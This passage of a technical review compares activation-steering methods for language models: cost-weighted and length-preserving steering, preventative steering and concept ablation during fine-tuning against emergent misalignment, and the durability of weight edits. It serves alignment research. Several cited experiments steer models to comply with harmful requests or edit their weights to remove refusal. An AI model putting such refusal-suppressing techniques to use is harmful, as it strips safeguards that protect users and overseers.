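At the best δ, no small adjustment that keeps the effect at ρ can lower the cost. For this to hold, the gradient of the cost, Gδ, must point along q, so δ must be a multiple of G⁻¹q. Scaling it to meet the constraint gives

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Then G⁻¹q = (0.25, 1) and qᵀG⁻¹q = 1.25, so the best step is (0.2, 0.8). All three steps in the table have a target effect of 1.

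| Step | δ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight along q | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.625 |
| Expensive direction projected out | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Cheapest | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 |

Projection works better than the plain step here, but it excludes a direction that could have helped. Disturbance to the model grows with the square of the movement along each axis, so the first small movement along the sensitive axis causes almost none.

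If all the disturbance weights are equal, the formula returns a step along q. It also does so if q lies along a single axis, because moving along the other axes would not help. The possible reduction in disturbance depends on how unequal the weights are and on whether q mixes directions with low and high weights. If the highest weight is κ times the lowest, a step along q disturbs the model at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times as much as the minimum. For κ = 4 this limit is 1.5625, which this example reaches.

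### FishBack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use KL divergence as the cost. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so it has no linear term there, and for small changes it is roughly quadratic:

D(original ‖ steered) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ,  with  G = JᵀHJ

J is the Jacobian of the later layers, the matrix that converts a small change at the steering layer into a change in the final hidden state. H is the Fisher information of the output, which gives the variance of the resulting changes in token scores. Entesari and colleagues used the same approximation without J because they steer after the last layer.

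The approximation is accurate for small changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compares predicted and measured divergence in 99 tests on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and all ratios were between 0.948 and 1.224. The approximation is unreliable for large changes, so FishBack takes up to 30 small steps and updates the direction after each one.

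Wang and colleagues tested three verb inflections: third person ("run" to "runs"), progressive ("running") and past tense ("ran"). They steered next-token predictions on passages of web text until the inflected forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the base and inflected forms. They interpolated to hit each level exactly, so the comparison is made at equal steering effect. Off-target divergence is the KL divergence over all other tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1.

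The competitors were CAA, Activation Addition, and three methods that fit their interventions to labelled data (ITI, ReFT and Representation Surgery). Each figure below is the median ratio of a competitor's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so a figure of 2 means the competitor caused twice as much divergence.

| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small, four layers | Llama-3-8B, early and middle layers | Qwen3-8B, early and middle layers |
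|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best competitor in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

Compared with CAA, FishBack reduced off-target divergence by 30% to 55% at the median, and it did better in about 70% of cases. The "best competitor" row uses the least disruptive of the other methods for each prompt, a choice no developer could make in advance. FishBack still did better in about two-thirds of cases.

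The last row is an ablation that steps straight along q but keeps the rest of the procedure. It shows that the cost matrix helps beyond the effect of recalculating the direction for each prompt. Using J to carry H back through the network also helps. On GPT-2 Small, using H at an earlier layer without this step gave 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's off-target divergence.

These reductions in disturbance are far below the theoretical maximum. On GPT-2 Small, the most disruptive direction disturbs the model at least 49 million times as much as the least disruptive one, which would allow a more than ten-million-fold reduction, but the median reduction was 1.3-fold.

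The comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached the target. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B, FishBack reached at least 98% of targets and CAA reached 56% to 62%, so the table leaves out many prompts on which CAA failed.

A bigger problem is that the off-target measure ignores all the verbs in Wang and colleagues' list. They kept only passages where the model's three most likely next tokens were all forms of those verbs, with at least 70% of the probability between them, so the measure covers at most 30% of the model's prediction. If steering replaced "run" with "walks" instead of "runs", the measure would not register the change of verb. Wang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the excluded tokens carry little probability, but this contradicts their own rule for selecting passages.

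### Why the gain disappears at late layers

FishBack's advantage largely disappeared about three-quarters of the way through the 8-billion-parameter models. After correction for multiple testing, it was significantly better there in only 1 of 18 comparisons on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen, compared with 15 of 17 and 15 of 18 at the earliest layers tested. On GPT-2 Small, it was still significantly better in all 18 comparisons at the last layer tested.

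Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to directions at late layers differing less in how much they disturb the model, which leaves less to gain from weighting them. On Qwen, the ratio between the largest and smallest disturbance fell from about 120,000 at the middle layer to 2,900 at the late one. But on Llama it barely changed, from 4,000 to 3,900, while the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 to 1. A ratio of 3,900 would also still allow weighting to reduce disturbance nearly a thousandfold. Their other explanation, that the gain depends on how q lies relative to the most disturbing directions, has better support. At the late layers, a measure of this alignment predicted which prompts benefited, with rank correlations of 0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen.

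Overcorrection may also play a part. To guarantee progress towards the target, Wang and colleagues fix the step's cosine similarity with q (at 0.5 on the larger models) and take only the sideways part of the step from the formula G⁻¹q. With some regularisation, the formula's own direction had a median cosine similarity with q of 0.82 at Llama's late layer and 0.87 at Qwen's. Lowering the similarity to 0.5 makes the sideways correction about 2.5 to 3 times as large as the formula prescribes. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the correction turns (0.2, 0.8) into (−0.1, 1.1), which disturbs the model by 0.625, no less than the plain step does. Overcorrection cannot be the whole explanation, because the correction was also about twice the prescribed size at the middle layers, where FishBack still had an advantage.

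### From verb endings to behaviours

Verb inflection is very different from the behaviours that developers usually want to steer. A few word pairs define the target, and the whole effect appears in the next token. Sycophancy can be worded in many ways and develop over a whole reply, so a suitable q is harder to find, and the divergence at one token misses most of what the model writes. Wang and colleagues did not test knowledge or reasoning.

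Picozzi applied the same cost matrix to preferences for true statements, resistance to sycophancy, and style. When reducing sycophancy in instruction-tuned models, the weighted steps had 8 to 74 times lower off-target divergence than steps straight along q with the same average effect. These reductions are much larger than FishBack's. One possible reason is that Picozzi used the regularised formula's direction without fixing its similarity to q, though the targets and models also differed.

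The theory also predicted well how much weighting reduces off-target divergence. Across 3,515 measurements, the ratio of the plain step's off-target divergence to the weighted step's was a median of 0.967 times the predicted ratio. The predictions became less accurate as the steps grew, as expected from a quadratic approximation. The weighted step's advantage was again largest at early to middle layers and shrank towards the output.

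FishBack calculates a new direction for every prompt, but Picozzi also built reusable updates. He computed each one from four example prompts, averaging G over four reference prompts, and applied it to eight new prompts. In four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the updates shifted the average odds towards the target in all 24 settings. They caused about 3 to 6 times less divergence on reference text than updates that ignored G. However, the reference text continued the same four prompts used to compute G, so this is weak evidence that averaging G protects other inputs.

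### Keeping the length fixed

Another view is that some of the damage comes from changing the activation's length rather than its direction. Suppose the activation is h = (0, 1) and the target direction is d = (1, 0). Adding 0.75d gives (0.75, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with d but is 25% longer than h. Spherical linear interpolation (Slerp) instead rotates h straight towards d until it reaches the chosen similarity. Here that gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction as (0.75, 1) but the same length as h.

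Changes in an activation's length matter more after normalisation than before it. A transformer normalises the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward component, which removes most changes in length. The length-preserving methods below intervene after this step, where nothing corrects the length of an added vector.

Angular Steering, from Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotates activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the difference of means for the behaviour. The other, b₂, is the main direction in which that difference varies between layers, made perpendicular to b₁. If h_P is the part of h that lies in the plane, then

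h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The developer sets the angle θ, and the part of h outside the plane does not change. Vu and Nguyen steered models with 3 to 14 billion parameters between refusing and complying, and tested them on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Accuracy stayed close to normal at every angle for every model except Qwen2.5-3B, where it dropped across about a third of the circle. These results come from a gated version, which rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁. Without the gate, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, so preserving the activation's length is not enough to prevent damage.

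Later papers differ on how strictly steering should preserve length. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that Angular Steering's practical formula does not preserve it. The formula above does preserve length, so the objection may concern the implementation. Switching to an exact rotation raised the success rate from below 3% to 74% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% on Qwen2.5-3B. But *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that strict preservation can sharply raise perplexity and reduce capability when the rotation is large. In its tests of strong steering, a setting that let the length change had the lowest perplexity.

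### COAST

COAST combines a fixed length with a cost matrix (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*). It scales the activation h to length 1 and looks for a replacement x, also of length 1, with a chosen cosine similarity c to the target direction d:

minimise over x:  (x − h)ᵀS(x − h)  subject to  ‖x‖ = 1  and  d · x = c

The method then restores the original length. For any other feature f, the side effect is the change in f · x. Ideally S would average over every feature a developer wants to protect, but nobody has a complete list. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the second moment of ordinary activations, S = E[hhᵀ], estimated from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place where they steer. This penalizes movement along directions that are often or strongly active in ordinary text.

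If all directions disturb the model equally, the solution is Slerp. Otherwise, the simple formula for δ doesn't apply because the length is fixed, so COAST starts from the Slerp point and takes one gradient step to reduce the disturbance, keeping the length and the similarity to d unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, then measured accuracy on the same six shortened benchmarks as Vu and Nguyen. At the same steering success rate, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than those steered with plain addition. On Gemma-2-9B, addition reduced accuracy by 10% to 20% when it succeeded on 30% to 40% of harmful requests.

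Their comparison with Slerp suggests that the cost matrix contributes little to this. The figures are averages over the whole range of steering angles.

| Model | Target effect, Slerp | Target effect, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
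| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

Average accuracy differs by at most 0.33 points, and Slerp is ahead on two of the four models. COAST scored higher on GSM8K on all four, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. That may be a real benefit for multi-step reasoning, but with 100 questions it could be noise.

Most of the gain over plain addition must therefore come from something that COAST and Slerp share. Both preserve the activation's length, which could explain the gain. Both also multiply the target similarity c by the size of the activation's existing similarity to d, so an activation almost perpendicular to d hardly moves, whereas plain addition pushes every activation equally. The experiments do not separate these two explanations. COAST also steered up to 30% more successfully than Angular Steering, but it used a separate direction at each location while Angular Steering used one throughout,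 so the improvement may not come from the rotation itself.

Taking only a single gradient step may limit how much the weighting matrix S helps. Nguyen and colleagues scale S so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and use a step size of 0.3. Without the constraints, the step would undo 60% of the change along the direction with the largest weight, but only 0.6% along a direction with a hundredth of that weight. They also derive an exact solution but report no benchmark results for it.

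On Qwen2.5-14B, the measure of damage, (x − h)ᵀS(x − h), correlated strongly with accuracy on each of the six benchmarks (r below −0.9). This result may not support S in particular, because the data points are settings of plain addition and COAST at different strengths. Stronger steering increases almost any measure of disturbance and also lowers accuracy, so the plain squared distance ‖x − h‖² might correlate just as well. A better test would compare interventions of equal size in different directions.

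### Common directions and sensitive directions

COAST's matrix S measures how strongly a direction is present in ordinary activations, while FishBack's matrix G measures how sensitive the output is to it. The two can differ because ordinary activations may share a large component that has mostly no effect on later layers. Moving along that component would incur a large penalty under S but a small one under G. Conversely, a direction that appears only in harmful requests incurs almost no penalty under S, even if the output is sensitive to it.

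A cost matrix that disagrees with the output's sensitivities can do more harm than using none. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the sensitivities are 4 and 1, but ordinary activations are usually larger along the second axis, so that S has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. Minimising the cost under S gives the step (0.8, 0.2). Its true cost is 1.3, more than twice that of the plain step and over three times the minimum.

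G describes only small changes around one prompt, so it can miss a threshold slightly further away, such as the point at which the model begins to refuse. In FishBack, G also covers only the next token. S does not depend on the current prompt, but it contains no information about how the model uses any direction.

S takes much less computation than G. A developer estimates S once, and COAST then generates text 0.9% to 4.0% more slowly than the unsteered model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, FishBack needs the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes to estimate G for one prediction, and its 30 steps add about 60 more. Repeating this for each token of a 500-token reply would take about 170,000 partial passes. Averaging G over reference prompts, as Picozzi does, would avoid most of that computation, but nobody has compared an averaged G with S on the same behaviour and benchmarks.

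## Steering during fine-tuning instead of at inference

Projecting or weighting a steering vector makes it less disruptive, but the developer still adds something to the activations of a finished model, at every token, and the weights never adapted to it. On another view, that is where the damage comes from. Steering should act while the weights are still changing, so that the developer can switch it off before anyone uses the model. (KL-then-steer also trains the weights, but it prepares them for a vector that stays in use.)

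Steering during fine-tuning only makes sense when the training might teach a model more than its developer intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The developer wants the model to learn the task without also picking up this broader behavior.

### Preventative steering

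Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) proposed a way to keep a model from becoming sycophantic during fine-tuning. The developer adds a sycophancy vector, computed as an ordinary difference of means, to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. While the vector is present, the model already behaves sycophantically enough to fit the training data, so gradient descent pushes the weights less toward sycophancy.

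Suppose an activation's component along the sycophancy vector is 1 in the original model, and the loss on some flattering training data is lowest when the component is 5. During training, the developer adds a steering shift s to the component. Training can also change the weights to add a shift w, which starts at zero, and it adjusts w until 1 + w + s = 5. When the developer removes s, the component is 1 + w = 5 − s.

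| Added during training, s | Shift learned, w | Component after removing s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |
| −4 | 8 | 9 |

At s = 4, the vector produces all the sycophancy that the training data reward, so the weights stay as they were. At larger values of s, it produces too much, and training compensates by making the model less sycophantic than it was originally. Steering against sycophancy during training (the last row) makes the model more sycophantic, because the weights have to compensate for the vector.

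Inference-time steering gives the same result in this example, because training without a vector brings the component to 5 and subtracting s afterwards leaves 5 − s. Any advantage of preventative steering must therefore come from something the example leaves out. One plausible source is that real fine-tuning changes many weights, producing a shift that varies from token to token. Subtracting a constant vector afterwards then removes too much at some tokens and too little at others. Preventative steering would leave less to cancel if it kept the weights from acquiring most of that shift.

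### Effects on existing knowledge and new facts

Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The researchers built training datasets that induce these traits, some indirectly. For instance, training on wrong answers to mathematics questions produced all three. They then measured trait expression and MMLU accuracy at different steering strengths. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the traits, but MMLU accuracy could fall as the strength increased. Adding the vector during training also limited the traits, with little or no drop in MMLU accuracy.

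MMLU mostly tests knowledge acquired before fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure whether steering interferes with learning. A follow-up by the same group tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 questions and answers. The researchers expected this to encourage hallucination, since new facts and invented ones are much alike when neither appeared in the model's earlier training. They applied both kinds of steering at all layers and compared them at the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level.

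| Setting | Steering strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 0 | 93% |
| Steered at inference | 2.0 | 37% |
| Steered preventatively | 1.25 | 79% |

With the two methods matched for effect, preventative steering kept 73 of the 87 points of accuracy that fine-tuning had added, while inference-time steering kept 31. Inference-time steering also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering left them intact. However, the inference-time losses are reversible. The weights still contain those facts, and accuracy returns to 93% when the developer switches the vector off, whereas facts that the model failed to learn under preventative steering are missing from the weights.

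A developer may not know in advance whether a dataset will induce a trait, so the effect of preventative steering during training on harmless data matters too. The same group fine-tuned Qwen on correct medical advice, and separately on medical answers that the model had written itself. Neither dataset induces the traits. With steering, the evil score stayed at zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, which matches the s = 6 row of the table. Few developers would object to this change in behaviour, but it comes from the steering and not the data. MMLU scores barely changed.

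An earlier check by the group used the evil vector at strength 3, which was enough to eliminate the trait when the training data contained medical mistakes. After fine-tuning on correct medical data, the model scored 72.3 on MMLU with steering and 68.8 without it, compared with 72.4 before fine-tuning. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% both with and without steering, so the steered model did not keep its score by failing to learn. The 3.5-point advantage comes from a single preliminary comparison, so it is better evidence that steering did no harm than that it helped.

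### The cost to other learning

The new-facts experiment suggests what side effects preventative steering has. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured them more directly in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 evil replies written entirely in capital letters. A selective method would keep the model from learning the evil but let it learn to write in capitals. They added the vector at one layer and scored evil from 0 to 100.

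| Steering strength | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |

At strength 1, steering removes a third of the trait with almost no side effects. Removing most of the trait also stops the model from learning the capitals, which no MMLU question would detect. Capitals and evil appeared together in every reply. This is a harder case than a dataset where the trait appears only occasionally, but it resembles the situation in which a developer would most want the method.

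Inoculation prompting, the prompt-based counterpart of preventative steering, has a similar trade-off. The developer adds an instruction such as "be evil" to the training examples and leaves it out at deployment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives the same explanation for the effect, that the instruction relieves the pressure on the model to express the trait in general. When Grant and colleagues set both methods so that the model still learned about half of the capitals, the evil score on held-out questions was 31.5 with prompts and 37.5 with steering, compared with 91.9 with no defence. A single fixed prompt cut the evil score to 1.8, but the model then learned only 2.4% of the capitals.

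### Is the vaccine explanation right?

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine and says it works by relieving the pressure described above. Grant and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the gradient, which determines how training would move each activation. They calculated its cosine similarity with the evil vector, counting movement towards the trait as positive. The values are small because the gradient has thousands of dimensions, but their sign shows the direction of the push. Without steering, the similarity was 0.0122, so the data were pushing the model towards evil. Steering at strength 2 changed it to −0.0214, which means training then pushed the model away from evil.

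The direction of this push matters. When the researchers forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to point away from the trait, with no steering at all, one epoch of training on evil data produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it towards the trait while training on normal data produced a score of 97.7. A random direction had no effect. (These are diagnostic experiments, not usable methods, since continuing them for longer destroyed the model's coherence.)

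But removing the push alone did nothing. With the component set to zero, the model still reached 89.6, evidently because it learned the trait through other directions. This counts against the simplest version of the vaccine explanation, in which the ideal dose supplies just as much of the trait as the data reward and leaves nothing for training to add. In the one-dimensional example, that dose is s = 4, where the loss is lowest and the gradient changes sign. Grant and colleagues found the corresponding point at a strength of about 0.75, but a model trained at strength 1 on the ordinary version of the evil data still scored 63.3. The score fell to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9, well into the range where the vector makes the training data harder to fit. So the method seems to work largely by exceeding the ideal dose, which makes training push against the trait. Inoculation prompts,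 by contrast, lowered the loss on the evil data, as the vaccine explanation predicts.

Overshooting also explains why preventative steering can remove a trait a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that scored 91.7 for evil and continued training it on evil data. Steering at strength 2 lowered its final score by 61 points relative to training without a defence. Their standard inoculation set-up, with three prompts, lowered it by less than one point.

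### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Instead of adding a direction during training, a developer can take it away. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, do this in three steps:

1. Find candidate directions, either by comparing activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and taking the principal components of the difference, or by using the features of a sparse autoencoder.
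2. Read the texts on which each direction is most active, and pick out those that represent an unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting the chosen directions out of its activations. Afterwards, run the model normally.

This is the same projection that SKOP applies to steering vectors, applied here to the activations. In the forward pass, it prevents later layers from using the concept. In the backward pass, no gradient flows through the deleted components because the projected activation does not depend on them, so the loss provides no signal for changing them.

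In the main test, the researchers wanted models to learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned in general. Some of the directions they ablated were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Ablating principal components reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 on Mistral-Small-24B, though they report a factor of 10 in their summary. The models still wrote insecure code. They were also much less misaligned than models that had learned to write equally insecure code from fewer examples, so ablation does more than slow down learning. Ablating random directions worked less well than ablating the ones the researchers had interpreted.

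Ablation can also stop a model from relying on a misleading cue. In one task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun. In the training data, that pronoun always matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession. A model trained normally learned the stereotype and failed when the test reversed it. On such tasks, ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed where the researchers could not isolate the relevant concept, as when a model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns.

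The method's main practical weakness is that someone must interpret each direction. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the evidence on misalignment covers only two models, and proposes stopping training early as a simpler baseline that needs no model-specific engineering. Ablation was less successful in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used it to try to stop narrow fine-tuning from leaving a recognisable bias in a model's activations. Projecting out five directions reduced the bias modestly, and much of it remained in every model.

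### Why adding and removing can both work

Surprisingly, adding a direction and deleting it both prevent a trait. One possible explanation is that deleting a direction sometimes amounts to adding it. The residual stream has no natural zero point, so a model's usual component along a misalignment direction might be −3. Setting it to zero then adds 3, as preventative steering would. If the usual component is +3, setting it to zero subtracts 3, which steers the model away from misalignment.

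After a reader raised this objection, Casademunt and colleagues tested ablation's effects on activations and gradients separately. Making the same change to the activations but letting gradients flow as usual worked nearly as well as full ablation on one of their two models, but did not reduce misalignment at all on the other. Blocking only the gradients, with the activations left alone, recovered most of the benefit on the second model but failed on the first.

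The reader predicted that ablation pushes the first model's activations towards misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues then trained both models with a fixed vector, the average component that ablation removes. Subtracting this vector, as ablation does, prevented misalignment in the first model, which matches the prediction. In the second model, adding the vector prevented misalignment. In both cases they had to make the vector three to five times longer to get close to the full effect.

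So ablation worked as preventative steering on one model and by blocking gradients on the other. It is still unclear why blocking gradients was enough on only one of them. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the first model may have had other misaligned directions it could learn just as easily. Grant and colleagues' result fits this suggestion, since their model learned to be evil without any gradient along the evil vector. If the suggestion is right, blocking gradients requires finding nearly every direction that could produce the trait. A preventative vector only has to produce the trait itself, even if training would have used a different direction.

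Preventative steering and ablation may therefore suit different problems. The reader speculated that preventative steering makes most sense when the model already has the mechanisms to turn the vector into the trait, as with emergent misalignment. Ablation seems better for misleading cues such as gender, when the developer wants the model to ignore gender altogether rather than shift its answers towards one gender.

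In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) show that steering with the wrong sign during fine-tuning can increase misalignment. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice while steering it away from a misalignment direction, and the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. The increase held for three random seeds, and random vectors of matched size did not produce it. They rightly present this as a warning against treating removal as a universal remedy. The result also matches the prediction in the last row of the one-dimensional table, which supports the logic of preventative steering. On insecure code, keeping fine-tuning perpendicular to a misalignment direction helped. Their explanation is that misalignment is an optional shortcut for learning insecure code but part of the solution for giving harmful advice.

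### Replications and failures

In later studies, preventative steering consistently preserves MMLU scores, but results vary on how well it prevents traits. Grant and colleagues found a reduction in each of nine settings, covering six traits and four models, but hallucination fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3-4B, hallucination hardly changed even at strength 3 (99.2 to 98.5), although steering at that strength reduced talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5.

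Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated replies while steering at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, trait expression after fine-tuning was 89% to 100%. The last column of the table gives the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after training on the hallucination data.

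| Model | Sycophancy at strength 3 | Hallucination at strength 3 | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Both of these studies steered a single layer, while the new-facts experiment steered every layer and brought hallucination back to its original level. The number of layers steered may explain much of the difference in results, though the datasets also differed.

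MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points over any series of strengths, and coherence did not fall. Checking only those two measures would have missed a side effect, because the hallucination vector changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and much of it may be repair, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while a second showed a small improvement and HarmBench showed no change. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller shifts could be noise. Tang and colleagues also steered the original models at inference, but those models had never learned the traits, so the results can't be used to compare the two methods' side effects at an equal effect on the trait.

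*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using nine tasks in which the training data showed one trait to learn and one to avoid. In one task, the data gave dangerous extreme-sports advice in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The paper scores each method on how much of the wanted trait it kept and how much of the unwanted trait it suppressed. Of the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs on average. Concept ablation and a KL penalty on neutral prompts did worse.

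The ranking of the last two warrants some caution. Riché and colleagues wanted the good trait to generalise to new inputs, but a KL penalty on neutral prompts discourages good and bad traits alike from generalising. They also found the directions to ablate differently from the original method, using a separate adapter trained on the unwanted trait. Their own method attaches that adapter during training and removes it afterwards. One variant of it kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals were wide.

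In three of the nine tasks, prompts could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait before training. Preventative steering did well on two of these, including one where the unwanted trait was writing in a cipher that the model had not yet learned. Preventative steering can therefore block a trait that the model doesn't already have. On the third task, the method failed to suppress sycophancy in a model without instruction training.

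Standard tests may also overstate how well these defences work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied inoculation prompting and two other remedies, and found that models which looked safe could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training data. It did not study preventative steering, but Grant and colleagues found a hint of the same problem there. Their steered model scored 33.3 for evil with the system prompt used in training and 4.8 with a different one, a drop of 28.5 points, compared with 6.7 points for the undefended model. A developer who tested the steered model only with the second prompt would have missed most of the remaining trait.

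### What the comparison with inference-time steering covers

These results support the view that steering a finished model causes avoidable damage, but only when the aim is to stop fine-tuning from teaching a trait. Preventative steering doesn't help a developer who wants to make an existing model more truthful for some requests and more playful for others, because each setting requires a new training run. Preventative steering also requires the developer to know which trait to guard against.

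Training-time steering can in principle also instil behaviour. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning to generate varied replies, from which the model learns a lasting preference for the desired behaviour. In contrastive weight steering, a method described by the research programme MATS, the developer fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then adds the difference between their weights to the model or subtracts it. This method often controlled behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than activation steering did before general capabilities declined. With either approach, the developer can no longer change the steering for each request.

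The inference-time baseline was also weak, because the new-facts experiment subtracted an unmodified vector at every layer. A method that deletes the vector's most harmful directions, as SKOP does, might have kept accuracy above 37%.

### Does steering written into the weights last?

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, so a change made at one stage has to survive the next. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied this for steering that a developer writes into the weights after training. If d is a direction of length 1 and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, then

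W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

removes the direction from everything W writes when a = 1, and weakens it when a is smaller. Replacing the minus with a plus amplifies it. The edited model needs no intervention at inference.

Glass and colleagues used this to suppress refusal and to shorten answers that were already brief in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned all the weights, using either supervised training on a general instruction dataset or reinforcement learning from a reward model. The figures are averages over the five models.

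| | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, supervised training undid 69% of the effect on refusal, and reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two procedures used different data, so this does not show that reinforcement learning itself preserves the effect better. The supervised dataset contained explicit refusals, though only in about 0.1% of the examples. It contained little that encouraged long answers, and the effect on brevity generally survived supervised training better than the effect on refusal did. Three Llama models kept all of the effect on brevity, while SOLAR-10.7B lost it entirely.

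Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even where refusal had fully returned, so the models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way. Glass and colleagues did not identify how. Developers therefore can't rely on inspecting the weights alone and need to test the behaviour again after each round of training.

Preventative steering leaves no edit in the model, so these figures do not apply to it directly. But nothing about the method suggests that its protection would last, and the comparison with a vaccine is misleading in this respect. In the one-dimensional example, a model trained with s = 4 ends up where it started. If someone later trains it on the same flattering data without the vector, the component rises to 5, as it would have the first time. The developer would have to add the vector again in every training run that might teach the trait.

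## Whether steering with fewer side effects beats prompting

Preventative steering is for developers who are still training a model. A developer who wants a finished model to behave differently can also put an instruction at the top of the prompt, such as "do not flatter the user". This doesn't require labelled examples, access to the activations or calibration. Most of the results so far compare steering methods with each other. They show that some methods damage a model less than plain addition does, but not that anyone should use them instead of an instruction.

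### The case for simply asking

One reason to expect less damage from a prompt than from an ordinary steering vector is that a prompt changes activations more selectively. An instruction changes a model's activations because later tokens attend to it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change by running the same reply through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector also pushes the tokens that the instruction would have barely changed.

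*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was an early large-scale study that compared prompting with steering and fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B answered ordinary requests while working in an assigned concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Prompting averaged 0.894. LoReFT, which trains low-rank edits to the activations, scored 0.741, and light fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.615. The best single steering vector, trained with a method called ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, compared with 0.239 for a difference of means and 0.165 for raw SAE directions.

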